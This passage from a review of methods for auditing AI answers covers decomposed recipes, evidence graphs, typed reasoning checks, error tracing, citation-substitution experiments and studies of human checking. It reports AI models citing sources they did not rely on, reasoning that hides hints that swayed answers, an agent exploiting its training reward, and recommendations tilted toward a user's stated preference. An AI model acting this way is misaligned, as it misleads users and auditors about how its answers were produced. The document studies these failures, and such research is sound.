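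The new recipe used two methods to reach its verdict. One examined the trial arms, as in the table. The other checked whether each paragraph indicated a placebo and combined the answers. Together they raised accuracy to 98%, but when Reppert and colleagues looked at the record of each step, they found that almost all of the improvement came from the paragraph method. Whenever the trial-arm method identified a possible placebo arm, it also concluded that participants might be able to tell which arm they were in, and so returned "unclear". The final accuracy alone would have suggested that reasoning about the arms worked.

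The researchers then wrote a simple keyword rule. It answered "no placebo" if the paper contained a term such as "open-label", which means participants know their treatment, and otherwise looked for words like "placebo". The rule was right 94% of the time, on only two fewer trials than the recipe. But it described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, compared with 65% for the recipe, because it copied the first sentence with a matching word. To describe the placebo, the recipe ranked the paragraphs by relevance and answered from several of them, since papers often spread the details across paragraphs.

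### Ought's case studies

Reppert and colleagues developed their recipes through what they call iterated decomposition. They started with a simple recipe, compared its answers with known correct ones, inspected the record to find the step that failed, improved that step and repeated the process. The table compares Elicit's existing method with the best recipe on papers held back for testing:

| Task | Answers tested | Before | After |
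|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the trial arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

On the question about following the treatment, for example, the researchers used the record to decide what to fix. In 80% of the errors, the system answered that the paper didn't mention the matter when it did. All 51 of these errors came from choosing the wrong paragraph. When the researchers supplied the right paragraphs by hand, accuracy rose from 53% to 77%, so they worked on the selection step first. They then found that the model often left out figures, and corrected this by giving it examples of experts' answers.

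Extra steps didn't always help. One version added a step that reread the selected paragraphs together and discarded any it classed as unnecessary. This lowered accuracy from 78% to 70% on the trial arms and from 61% to 54% on adherence to the treatment.

These results are from 2022 models, and the recipes helped mostly by getting a model to use the right parts of a long paper. Current models can read whole papers, so the same recipes might add much less today. The developers also had the correct answers when they looked for faulty steps, while an auditor usually has to judge a step without knowing the answer.

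### The prediction about outcome-based training

In January 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead, because models were too weak to do complex tasks without splitting them up. But they expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless there were better tools to support it. They thought this would lead to systems that look good to their evaluators and may deceive or manipulate users.

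The first part has largely come true in how developers train models. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the standard recipe for training language model agents. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. For agents that analyse data, success generally means a correct final answer. Some newer methods also reward individual actions, such as writing code that runs without error. The best current models write out long chains of reasoning, and nobody designs those steps in advance the way Ought's developers did.

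This does not show that training on outcomes alone always gives better answers. *VeriGraph* includes a direct comparison, in which it did worse.

### VeriGraph's evidence graph

VeriGraph is an agent that answers questions about data by writing Python code. While it works, it builds a graph of nodes joined by arrows. Some nodes hold data, such as a table or a total, and others hold claims in ordinary language. The arrows run from evidence to whatever depends on it and never form a loop.

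Suppose a trustee asks whether the foundation put schools ahead of museums in 2024. The agent could answer in four steps:

1. Its code filters the grants table and calculates `school_total` as 198,000 and `museum_total` as 45,000. A program works out from the code which values each total depends on.
2. An instruction called `bind` turns each total into a claim. The agent writes "School grants came to {school_total} dollars", and the program fills in the number.
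3. An instruction called `infer` records a new claim, "Schools were the higher priority", with the two earlier claims as its premises and a written reason.
4. An instruction called `submit_answer` marks this claim as the answer. The program then keeps only the part of the graph that leads to it.

A trustee can accept both totals and still dispute the inference. Perhaps only three museums applied, and the foundation funded all of them.

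The program rejects a `bind` that refers to a value that doesn't exist and an `infer` whose premises are not earlier claims. As with SymGen, the words around a correct number can still be false, for example if the agent describes $198,000 as the amount schools requested. Based on Jin and colleagues' description, the check would also accept a value that the agent had typed directly into the code, and an auditor would have to read the code to notice.

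Jin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to work this way. It first learned from about 36,000 examples, then practised through reinforcement learning with a reward that, in outline, has three parts:

reward = share of code steps that ran + average inference score + score for the final answer

A second model scores each inference 1 if it follows from its premises and −0.5 if it doesn't. With two sound inferences and one unsound one, the average is (1 + 1 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5. The agent therefore loses reward for an unsupported inference even if the final answer is correct.

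Jin and colleagues measure how well the graph supports an answer by dividing the answer into single claims and calculating the share that a judge model can recover from the evidence shown. The share was 87.6% for VeriGraph and 78.5% for the next best agent, GPT-5.4 with a code tool. Across four benchmarks, VeriGraph scored 73.7 overall, about the same as Claude 4.5 Opus (73.2). It was weaker on long research reports, where a judge gave its content 3.31 points, compared with at least 4.6 for leading commercial models that answered directly from the files. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for flowing prose, but reports with less content would also score lower.

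The comparison of training methods bears on Ought's prediction:

| Training | Overall score | Claims recoverable from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for final answers only | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| Examples, then rewards for steps and answers | 73.7 | 87.6% |

Rewarding only final answers gave worse results on both measures than using no reinforcement learning. This is evidence against the idea that supervising steps must reduce accuracy, but it comes from a small model that had already learned to build graphs. It doesn't show what outcome-based training could achieve with a much larger model and no graph, or whether such training leads to deception.

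An answer can be poor even when its claims are well supported. Jin and colleagues trained another version of the model on short exercises but never on complete solutions. Although 95% of its claims could be recovered from the evidence, it scored 6.2 on questions about single tables, compared with 73.6 for the full version.

### VeryTrace's typed steps

VeriGraph has to learn to build its graph. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) instead takes reasoning written by an ordinary model and translates it into a formal language. Each step gets a type, which determines how the system checks it.

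Take a question that states a rule: "The foundation made nine school grants totalling $198,000. If the average is above $20,000, the board must review them. Must it?" The translated reasoning might have these steps:

| Step | Type | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| There were nine grants totalling $198,000 | Assume | A model compares it with the facts in the question |
| average = 198,000 ÷ 9 = 22,000 | Compute | A program repeats the calculation |
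| The average is above $20,000, so the rule applies | Deduce | A model judges whether this follows |
| The board must review the grants | Conclude | A model judges whether the earlier steps establish it |

A program also checks that every step relies only on the question's facts, its assumptions or earlier steps. If the reasoning gave the average as $23,000, the report would identify the second step and the mismatch. The original model would then use this feedback to try again, up to five times.

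The translation can introduce new errors. If the original reasoning omitted the $20,000 rule, a model translating it might omit the rule too, and the checks would pass. VeryTrace therefore has a model extract the facts and rules from the question before it receives any reasoning. Skipping this stage lowered success on robot planning problems from 94.7% to 88.4%, but slightly improved results on puzzles about family relationships.

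The main comparison used Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking both for the reasoning and for every check that needed a model. Chain-of-Verification, the better of two rival methods, has the model write questions to test its own draft.

| Task | Model alone | Chain-of-Verification | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.3% | 86.7% | 90.0% |
| Robot planning | 60.3% | 70.0% | 89.3% |
| Family relationships | 36.0% | 70.3% | 70.0% |

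The gain in mathematics amounts to only two more correct answers, because there were just 30 problems. The planning result is more convincing, with a gain of 29 percentage points on 300 problems. In planning, a program can check at every step whether the robot has entered a forbidden square. VeryTrace did no better than the competing method on puzzles about family relationships. According to Zhong and colleagues, programs carried out 80.7% of the computation checks in mathematics but only 2.8% in the family puzzles, which require almost no calculation.

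Another test replaced the mechanical checks with a model's judgements. The success rate fell from 82% to 77% on the largest planning problems and rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest. Mechanical checks seem to matter more as the chain of steps gets longer.

### Measures for checking claim by claim

In February 2026, Rasheed and colleagues proposed four measures of auditability, designed for a graph of sources, reasoning steps and claims in which labelled arrows show whether one node supports, contradicts or refines another. Suppose an answer about the school grants makes five claims. If four of them have a complete path back to a source, coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. If the reports disagree on two points and the answer mentions one, contradiction transparency is 0.5. If an accountant takes two, three and ten minutes to verify three of the claims, audit effort averages five minutes per claim.

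Coverage is easy to compute once the graph exists. To compute contradiction transparency, someone must first find all the conflicts, including those the system missed. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind a claim as a quick way to estimate audit effort. That count could mislead, because an accountant can check ten additions faster than one disputed inference.

This is a proposal, and the paper's scores for two contrasting designs only illustrate the formulas. Rasheed and colleagues also want systems to check claims while writing and to keep unverified ones out of later work, but they offer no experiment showing how much this would improve a report. The results from *VeriGraph* are closer to a test, since its measure of recoverable claims resembles coverage and soundness combined.

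### Locating an error and repairing one part

When a final report contains an error, a record of the steps can show which of them to fix. *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, published in August 2026, does this for three open-source research systems in which several models pass text to one another. Its method takes a sentence in the final report that the cited sources don't support and compares it with the text the last model received. If that model passed on its input correctly, the method repeats the comparison for the model that supplied the text, and continues back until it finds the model that introduced the error.

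Each error gets one of four labels. The model may have invented something, relied on notes that had no citation, dropped the citations altogether or kept too few of them. The results for Nvidia's system, AI-Q, show why it helps to trace errors as well as count them:

| Part of AI-Q | Share of its own sentences with a mistake | Share of the final report's errors traced to it |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher, summarising results | 62.0% | 0.4% |
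| Researcher, writing notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator, writing the report | 30.9% | 84.7% |

Most of the errors that readers see arose when the orchestrator wrote the final text. A developer who looked only at the first column of figures would start with the researcher, but many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, which it might be able to repair without new research.

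The tracing method may overstate the orchestrator's share of errors. It works backwards and stops at the first error it finds, so if the researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, it counts only the orchestrator's error. The method's verdicts also come from a model, and they matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

The study then tested two changes to AI-Q separately. One gave the orchestrator short extracts from the web pages instead of the researcher's notes. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each change raised citation recall from about 64.5% to 70%, and overall report quality stayed the same. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The developers could try each change without retraining a model or redesigning the rest of the system.

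### Reusing the parts that passed

If a system records what each step depends on, an auditor can keep the earlier checks that a change doesn't affect. Suppose staff correct a cell in which a model entered $76,000 for a $31,000 grant. They would need to recalculate the total and the average, and recheck any claim that relies on them. They could keep the count of school grants because it doesn't depend on the amounts. In a graph like VeriGraph's, a program could find the affected claims by following the arrows forward from the corrected cell.

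This saves less work when one early choice affects everything. If the foundation decides that "2024 grants" should refer to the report year, the selection of rows changes, and every result based on it needs another check. VeryTrace doesn't yet save work in either case, because it translates and checks the whole chain again after a repair. Zhong and colleagues list checking only the changed parts as future work.

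Developers can also reuse the design of a step. Ought's best recipe for finding out whether participants followed a treatment was also the best one it tried for questions about language-processing papers, where accuracy rose from 38% to 69%. The new results still needed checking, but the developers didn't have to design a new way to select paragraphs and write answers.

### The arithmetic of a chain of steps

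A chain can fail often even if each step is quite reliable. Suppose that an answer needs ten steps, that each is right 95% of the time, and that the answer is right only if all ten are. If errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another no more or less likely, the probability that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Now suppose that a checker catches 80% of the errors, that every caught error gets a correct repair, and that the checker never spoils a correct step. The error rate per step falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%, so the probability becomes:

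0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

The checks reduce the number of wrong answers from 40 in 100 to about 10. Real checkers also reject some correct work. On a set of primary-school mathematics problems, VeryTrace's verifier accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of correct ones. If those rates applied to 100 answers of which 60 were right, the verifier would accept about 53 right answers and four wrong ones. About 93% of the accepted answers would be correct, but the system would have to redo or withhold the other 43 answers, including about seven correct ones.

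The independence assumption can make the first calculation too pessimistic. If all ten steps depended on one reading of the question, and so always succeeded or failed together, the answer would be right 95% of the time. The formula should also include a step for combining the results. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that models still got about 40% of questions wrong when they had answered all the sub-questions correctly. Jin and colleagues found that answers with larger evidence graphs scored lower, which fits the idea that errors accumulate, although the questions behind large graphs were probably harder too.

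Errors that the system and the checker share make the second calculation too optimistic. A checker that is the same model, or that reads the same notes, may repeat the mistake it should catch. Let s be the share of errors that the checker also makes and therefore never catches. If it still catches 80% of the others, then:

remaining error rate per step = 0.05 × (s + 0.2 × (1 − s))

| Share of errors the checker shares | Error rate per step after checking | All ten steps right |
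|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 90% |
| A quarter | 2% | 82% |
| Half | 3% | 74% |
| All | 5% | 60% |

A second checker doesn't help much if it has the same blind spots. If neither checker shares the system's errors, adding a second, independent checker that catches 80% of what the first missed would raise the chance that all ten steps are right from 90% to 98%. If both checkers share half of the system's errors, adding the second would raise that chance only from 74% to 77%.

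In the school grants example, both models could wrongly assume that "2024" means the report year. The second model would then approve the query, and a program that reruns it would get seven grants again. A staff member who knows that the foundation dates grants by award year could catch the mistake at the first step.

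## Whether the steps shown are the steps that produced the answer

Correcting a faulty step improves an answer only if the answer depends on that step. A database query's result always depends on the query, but a language model's answer may depend on something other than the reasoning it writes out or the citations it adds. An auditor could then approve every line without examining what produced the answer.

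### Executed and reported steps

An executed step is one that a program runs, and its output becomes the answer or feeds into the next step. A reported step is the system's description of how it reached the answer, which it may have written to fit the answer. An auditor can often tell them apart by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, rerunning the grant query with a different year column changes the count, but replacing "(report 7)" with "(report 12)" in a finished RAG answer doesn't change the amount beside it.

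The table starts with the clearest case of an executed step and ends with the clearest case of a reported one:

| What the user sees | Its connection to the answer | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| SQL query | The database runs it, and the result is the answer | Why the model chose that query |
| Subquestions answered separately | The model receives the sub-answers as text and combines them | Other influences on the final choice |
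| Written reasoning | The model has the reasoning in view as it writes the answer | Influences that the reasoning doesn't mention |
| Citation | The model or a search program attaches it to a statement | Whether the statement came from memory or another passage |

Some systems can't produce faithful citations because of how they work. Wallat and colleagues describe systems that write the whole answer first and then search for documents to support it. Others retrieve documents before answering but still add the citations in a separate search afterwards. Citations that the model writes together with the answer may be faithful, but they aren't guaranteed to be.

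Developers can also turn reasoning into steps that a computer executes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and a computer runs the program to get the answer. Young notes that the method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be expressed as a program.

Many systems show both the steps that were run and the model's reports of what it did. In VeriGraph, code computes the totals, but the reason the agent gives for an inference is a report. A text-to-SQL system may add a sentence such as "I counted schools with a 2024 award" above its query. If the sentence and the query don't match, the number came from the query, provided the database ran that query. An auditor can confirm that from the database's log.

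### Planting a phrase in another passage

In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published a test for post-rationalised citations. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere designed for RAG. It writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
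3. The model answers the question again.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The phrase adds no facts to the passage, so a model that cites what it relied on should have no reason to cite the altered passage. The results depended heavily on where the researchers put the phrase:

| Passage with the added phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
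| A random passage | 12% |
| One that the model had cited for something else | 55% |
| One that the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations. That figure is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation in the variant where planting worked best, not a rate for ordinary citations. The experiment also had no control run in which everything but the phrase was the same.

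### A repetition with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence and planted four consecutive words from the answer.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

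They calculate how much of the effect is due to the planted words as:

attributable rate = planted rate − control rate

The planted rate is the share of trials in which the model cites a passage with the planted words, and the control rate is the share in which it cites the same passage without them. In the main variant, the words go into a retrieved passage that the original answer did not cite. The control input is then identical to the original input, and the model always outputs its most probable next word, so it repeats its original answer and the control rate is zero.

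On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions about facts in Wikipedia, the model cited the altered passage in 52 of 371 trials, or 14.0%. The rates on the other three question sets were 9.1% (QAMPARI), 14.8% (HAGRID) and 2.9% (RAGTruth). RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, but Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which of these differences lowered the rate.

These rates are far below 57%, partly because of how the researchers counted. Wallat and colleagues included only trials in which the second answer repeated the copied phrase, which happened 63% to 70% of the time, whereas Khan and Bhuyan included every trial. If Wallat and colleagues had also included every trial, their rate would still have been at least 36% (57% of 63%), even if none of the added trials had counted towards it. The models, the phrases and the rule of one citation per sentence may explain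 the rest of the difference.

The control made the biggest difference in a variant that planted the words in a passage the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited this passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of trials. Without the planted words, it did so in 100% of trials, because the researchers had chosen passages that already had a citation. The high rate with planted words is therefore not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. On Natural Questions, the attributable rate was 84.1% − 100% = −15.9 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations on the sentence they had copied from, the rate was positive on all four sets, between 10.6 and 19.7 points. The 55% in the earlier study came from the same kind of passage, but Wallat and colleagues say they looked for a citation on the copied phrase, which should avoid most of this problem.

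Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. Reinforcement learning had rewarded these agents mainly for correct final answers. The table gives the attributable rates in the main variant:

| Question set | Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
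| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did detectably better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did worse on RAGTruth. The lack of improvement is to be expected, since the reward doesn't penalize an agent for giving the right answer with the wrong citation. The samples were generally too small to detect changes of less than about seven points, so a slight improvement is still possible. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search for their own.

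### What a moved citation proves

The Joker example shows that a few words can redirect a citation, which makes the citation weak evidence of where the answer came from. The model may have read the answer in the passage about Ledger both times and then chosen a citation by looking for matching words, or it may have known the answer from training. The moved citation fits both explanations, so it does not prove that the model ignored its first source.

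Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could instead be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the added words are now there. The cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker, so the four extra words brought it close to stating the answer. Khan and Bhuyan did not examine a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applies.

A citation that appears in both runs is also weak evidence that the model used the passage. If the model learned during training who played the Joker, it could cite the passage about Ledger both times without using it.

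van Dort and Heuss have more direct evidence that citing and answering can come apart. After identifying the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that affect citation, they multiplied the outputs of those parts by 1.2. This restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Reducing the outputs removed nine of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. The model could therefore gain or lose a citation while its answer stayed the same, although this does not show which answers came from memory.

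### Changing the fact in the passages

A more direct way to find out where an answer came from is to change the fact in the passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one in every passage, and asked again. They classified the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original.

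Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967 when given passages that dated the first iPhone to 1967. When passages were altered to say the Seljuk Empire began in 1866, it gave the true date, 1037, but cited two of the altered passages.

By this measure, the share of claims that came from memory ranged across six models from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model tested to 15.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. The largest Qwen model tested, which has 14 billion parameters, had a rate of 13.3%. In the four models that cited regularly, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had a citation, so a reader could rarely identify them by a missing citation.

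The first version of the test gave much higher rates because it left the titles of the passages unchanged. A model could still read "2016" in the title "2016 Summer Olympics" when the text below it said 2029. Changing the titles as well lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the same model, it was 4.6% when the date was two to five years off, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is 150 years off can be good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest changes the best guide to where answers come from. The largest Qwen model often gave the planted date but added that it looked wrong, and the researchers counted these answers as coming from the passages.

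Even with small changes, the test shows only which source the model follows when the passages conflict with its memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. In the original run, both sources gave the same value, so the answer could have come from either or both.

Automatic checks of citation support could not identify which claims came from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models citing passages that agree with what they remember. That is a good reason to expect support checks to miss post-rationalisation in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the altered passages in the test no longer contained the value in any claim from memory. The checks still missed the mismatch, which a person comparing 1037 with 1866 would probably catch.

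The most successful detectors compared the model's predictions for the disputed value with and without the passages. But at most 45% of the claims they flagged came from memory, so users who followed the flags would mostly have been checking sound citations.

An organisation can run the substitution test on its own documents. The foundation could change $10,000 to $12,000 in a copy of report 7 and ask the model about Ashby Primary again. If it still answers $10,000, staff should first check whether the old figure is still in another report or an outdated copy, because a model is unlikely to have memorised an unpublished grant.

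### The 2023 decomposition experiment

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways for a model to show its steps. In chain of thought, the model reasons in ordinary prose before answering. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes subquestions and answers them one by one in the same text. In factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate session that doesn't contain the original question, then combines the answers.

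A model might be asked whether Scooby-Doo, a cartoon Great Dane, could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With factored decomposition, it answers "How big is an average Great Dane?" without the pouch question in its context. This makes it harder for the model to adjust the size to suit an answer it is already biased towards.

The researchers used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. Since they couldn't observe the model's actual reasoning, they used three indirect tests of faithfulness:

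- They cut the reasoning short at different points and recorded how often the model still reached the same answer. A higher truncation score means that the model needed more of its reasoning.
- They had a model insert a mistake into a step and continue the reasoning from there, then checked whether the answer changed.
- They biased the prompt, either by having the user suggest a wrong answer or by making "A" the right answer in every example.

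| Method | Accuracy | Truncation score | Answers changed by a mistake | Accuracy change with a biased prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 10.8 | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 11.7 | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 20.5 | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Factored decomposition did best on all three faithfulness tests, but it was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. It was still more accurate than giving the model examples and asking for an answer without reasoning (79.7%). Some of its errors came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question.

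Splitting the question into sub-questions reduced the influence of the user's suggestion but did not remove it. A suggested wrong answer lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, compared with 21.3 for chain of thought. When the model combines the sub-answers, it is given the original question again and can ignore any sub-answers that don't fit the suggestion.

The test with inserted mistakes can underestimate faithfulness. If the mistake halves a Great Dane's weight, the dog still won't fit in the pouch, so a model that relies on every step should give the same answer. The experiment also covered only one model, now several generations old, so its figures are weak evidence about current models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected that training models to decompose questions might reduce the loss of accuracy.

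### Written reasoning since 2025

Later studies have mostly tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Researchers often add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as the user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

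Young tested 12 models with publicly available parameters on 498 questions. How often a model acknowledged the hint it was given ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The models acknowledged some kinds of hint much less often than others. For example, they acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion 53.9% of the time.

The figures also depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

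A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models suppress the acknowledgement, although final answers may also omit it because they are shorter. Either way, users who see only the final answer will usually not learn that a hint changed it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might prompt a model to reconsider option C, which it then chooses because it finds a sound argument for it. The written argument explains the choice even if it omits the professor's opinion. The paper also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence, so counting mentions can understate or overstate how faithful the reasoning is.

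Search agents produce a longer record, which alternates between reasoning, searches and results. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, scored three links in this record from 0 to 1. On questions that require facts from several documents, Search-R1 scored as follows:

| Link | Score |
|---|---|
| The search follows from the reasoning before it | 0.817 |
| The reasoning makes proper use of the search results | 0.564 |
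| The answer follows from the last piece of reasoning | 0.774 |

The agent's searches usually matched the need stated in its reasoning, but its next reasoning step often ignored or misused the results. A variant of Search-R1 with an additional reward for correct formatting answered slightly more questions correctly than the standard version, but its average score for using the results was only 0.363, compared with 0.608. The variant often started another search without discussing the documents it had just received.

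Xu and colleagues then trained an agent with VERITAS, a method that adds rewards for these links to the reward for a correct answer. The best version rewarded proper use of the results. The average score for that link rose from 0.608 to 0.697 across seven question sets, and the share of correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. Introducing the reward at the start of training raised the link score to 0.766 but left the share of correct answers at 43.3%. The researchers took this as a sign that the agent had learned to exploit the reward.

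The link score may have risen partly because the agent adapted to the scorer, since the same model supplied the rewards during training and the scores afterwards. That model had agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. The scores also measure whether neighbouring steps fit together, which is closer to citation support than to causal reliance. An agent could choose its answer first and still write a record that scored well.

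### When the user can confirm the evidence

If a foundation employee opens report 12 and finds that Corran High received $20,000, the report establishes the amount whether the model read it there or remembered it from a press release. Historians also look up sources to cite for dates they already know, and readers don't think less of the footnotes. This suggests that auditors with limited time should check support and completeness first and worry less about where the model got a statement.

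Khan and Bhuyan would object that a reader who follows the citation to the Batman cartoon will be reassured to find the answer's words there. But the words are there only because the researchers added them. In an ordinary collection, the plot summary would never mention Heath Ledger, and the reader would see that it doesn't support the claim.

Faithfulness matters more when sources disagree. Suppose one report says Corran High's science club has 30 members, another says it has 40, and the user's question assumes 40. A model can accept the user's figure and cite the report that agrees with it. A reader who opens that report will find the number, but won't learn that the other report exists or that the model chose its source to fit the user's assumption.

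Faithfulness also matters when documents change. If a public body corrects a figure in its guidance, it expects the system to give the new one. A model that answers from memory may repeat the old figure and cite the corrected page. Someone who checked the system's citations before the correction would have found nothing wrong. The substitution test measures something close to this risk. Even when the dates were changed only slightly, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original value in about one in 22 claims.

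Checking the evidence is least adequate when the answer is a recommendation. Suppose staff ask which of two schools should receive the next grant and mention that the director prefers Corran High. The model recommends Corran High and gives four reasons, all supported by the reports. It might have given four equally accurate reasons for Dale Road School if the director had preferred that one. Staff can test this by asking the question several times with the director's preference and several times without it. If the recommendation consistently differs between the two versions, the preference helped decide it, even though every stated reason is true.

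## How well people catch errors when they are given something to check

Repeating a question, opening a cited report or reading a query helps only if someone does it and notices any errors. Researchers have measured whether people make such checks and whether they catch errors, mostly in experiments with small groups and short tasks.

### How often people look at the evidence

In the experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated how much they trusted a chatbot's answers. Some answers had citations, and some of those citations were random. The researchers tracked each participant's mouse to see who checked a citation. Participants checked at least one citation in 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the 197 people who received citations, 83 checked at least one. Each person saw about ten answers with citations, and those 83 people checked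 citations in only two or three of them on average.

People who checked citations trusted the answers less. They may have lost trust because of what they found, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without any citations (p = 0.38), which is appropriate because a random source doesn't support the answer. However, people checked only one answer in ten.

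These participants had nothing at stake. An accountant who has to defend a figure to trustees would probably check more often, but experienced users also skip checks. In *MUSE*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven people who regularly use AI tools to analyse data. Some didn't inspect each intermediate step and relied on the tool unless its output seemed wrong. People who work this way notice a crash or an empty table but miss errors that leave the output looking normal.

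### Full documents, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how well people judge AI answers when they do check them. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States and gave them three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, an AI system had filled in five fields, such as the location of the study and its main finding. Participants marked each of the 15 answers as correct or incorrect.

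The system's own answers were all correct, so the researchers had the same model write plausible wrong ones and used them for 30% of the answers. In one article, scientists in Scotland had left food out for predators to keep them away from birds' nests. The main finding was that attacks on nests fell from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer gave it as a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

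The first group of participants had a searchable PDF of the full article. The second had the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The third had an explanation written by a language model and could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
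| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence in the judgement (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The times directly measure what Rasheed and colleagues call audit effort. Passages cut it by more than a quarter and explanations by almost half. The small differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and all three groups were about equally confident. Based on these rows alone, the explanations seem worth providing.

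The acceptance rates show the problem. Since 70% of the answers were correct, a perfect judge would have accepted 70%. People with explanations accepted 86.5%, and Irons and colleagues found that they were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either of the other groups. The size of the gap can be estimated from the table. Let a be the share of correct answers that people accepted and w the share of wrong answers that they accepted. Then:

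answers accepted = 0.7a + 0.3w

correct judgements = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.6w − 0.3, so:

w = (answers accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the group with explanations, w = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.60. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

| Estimate | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
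| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Share of the accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

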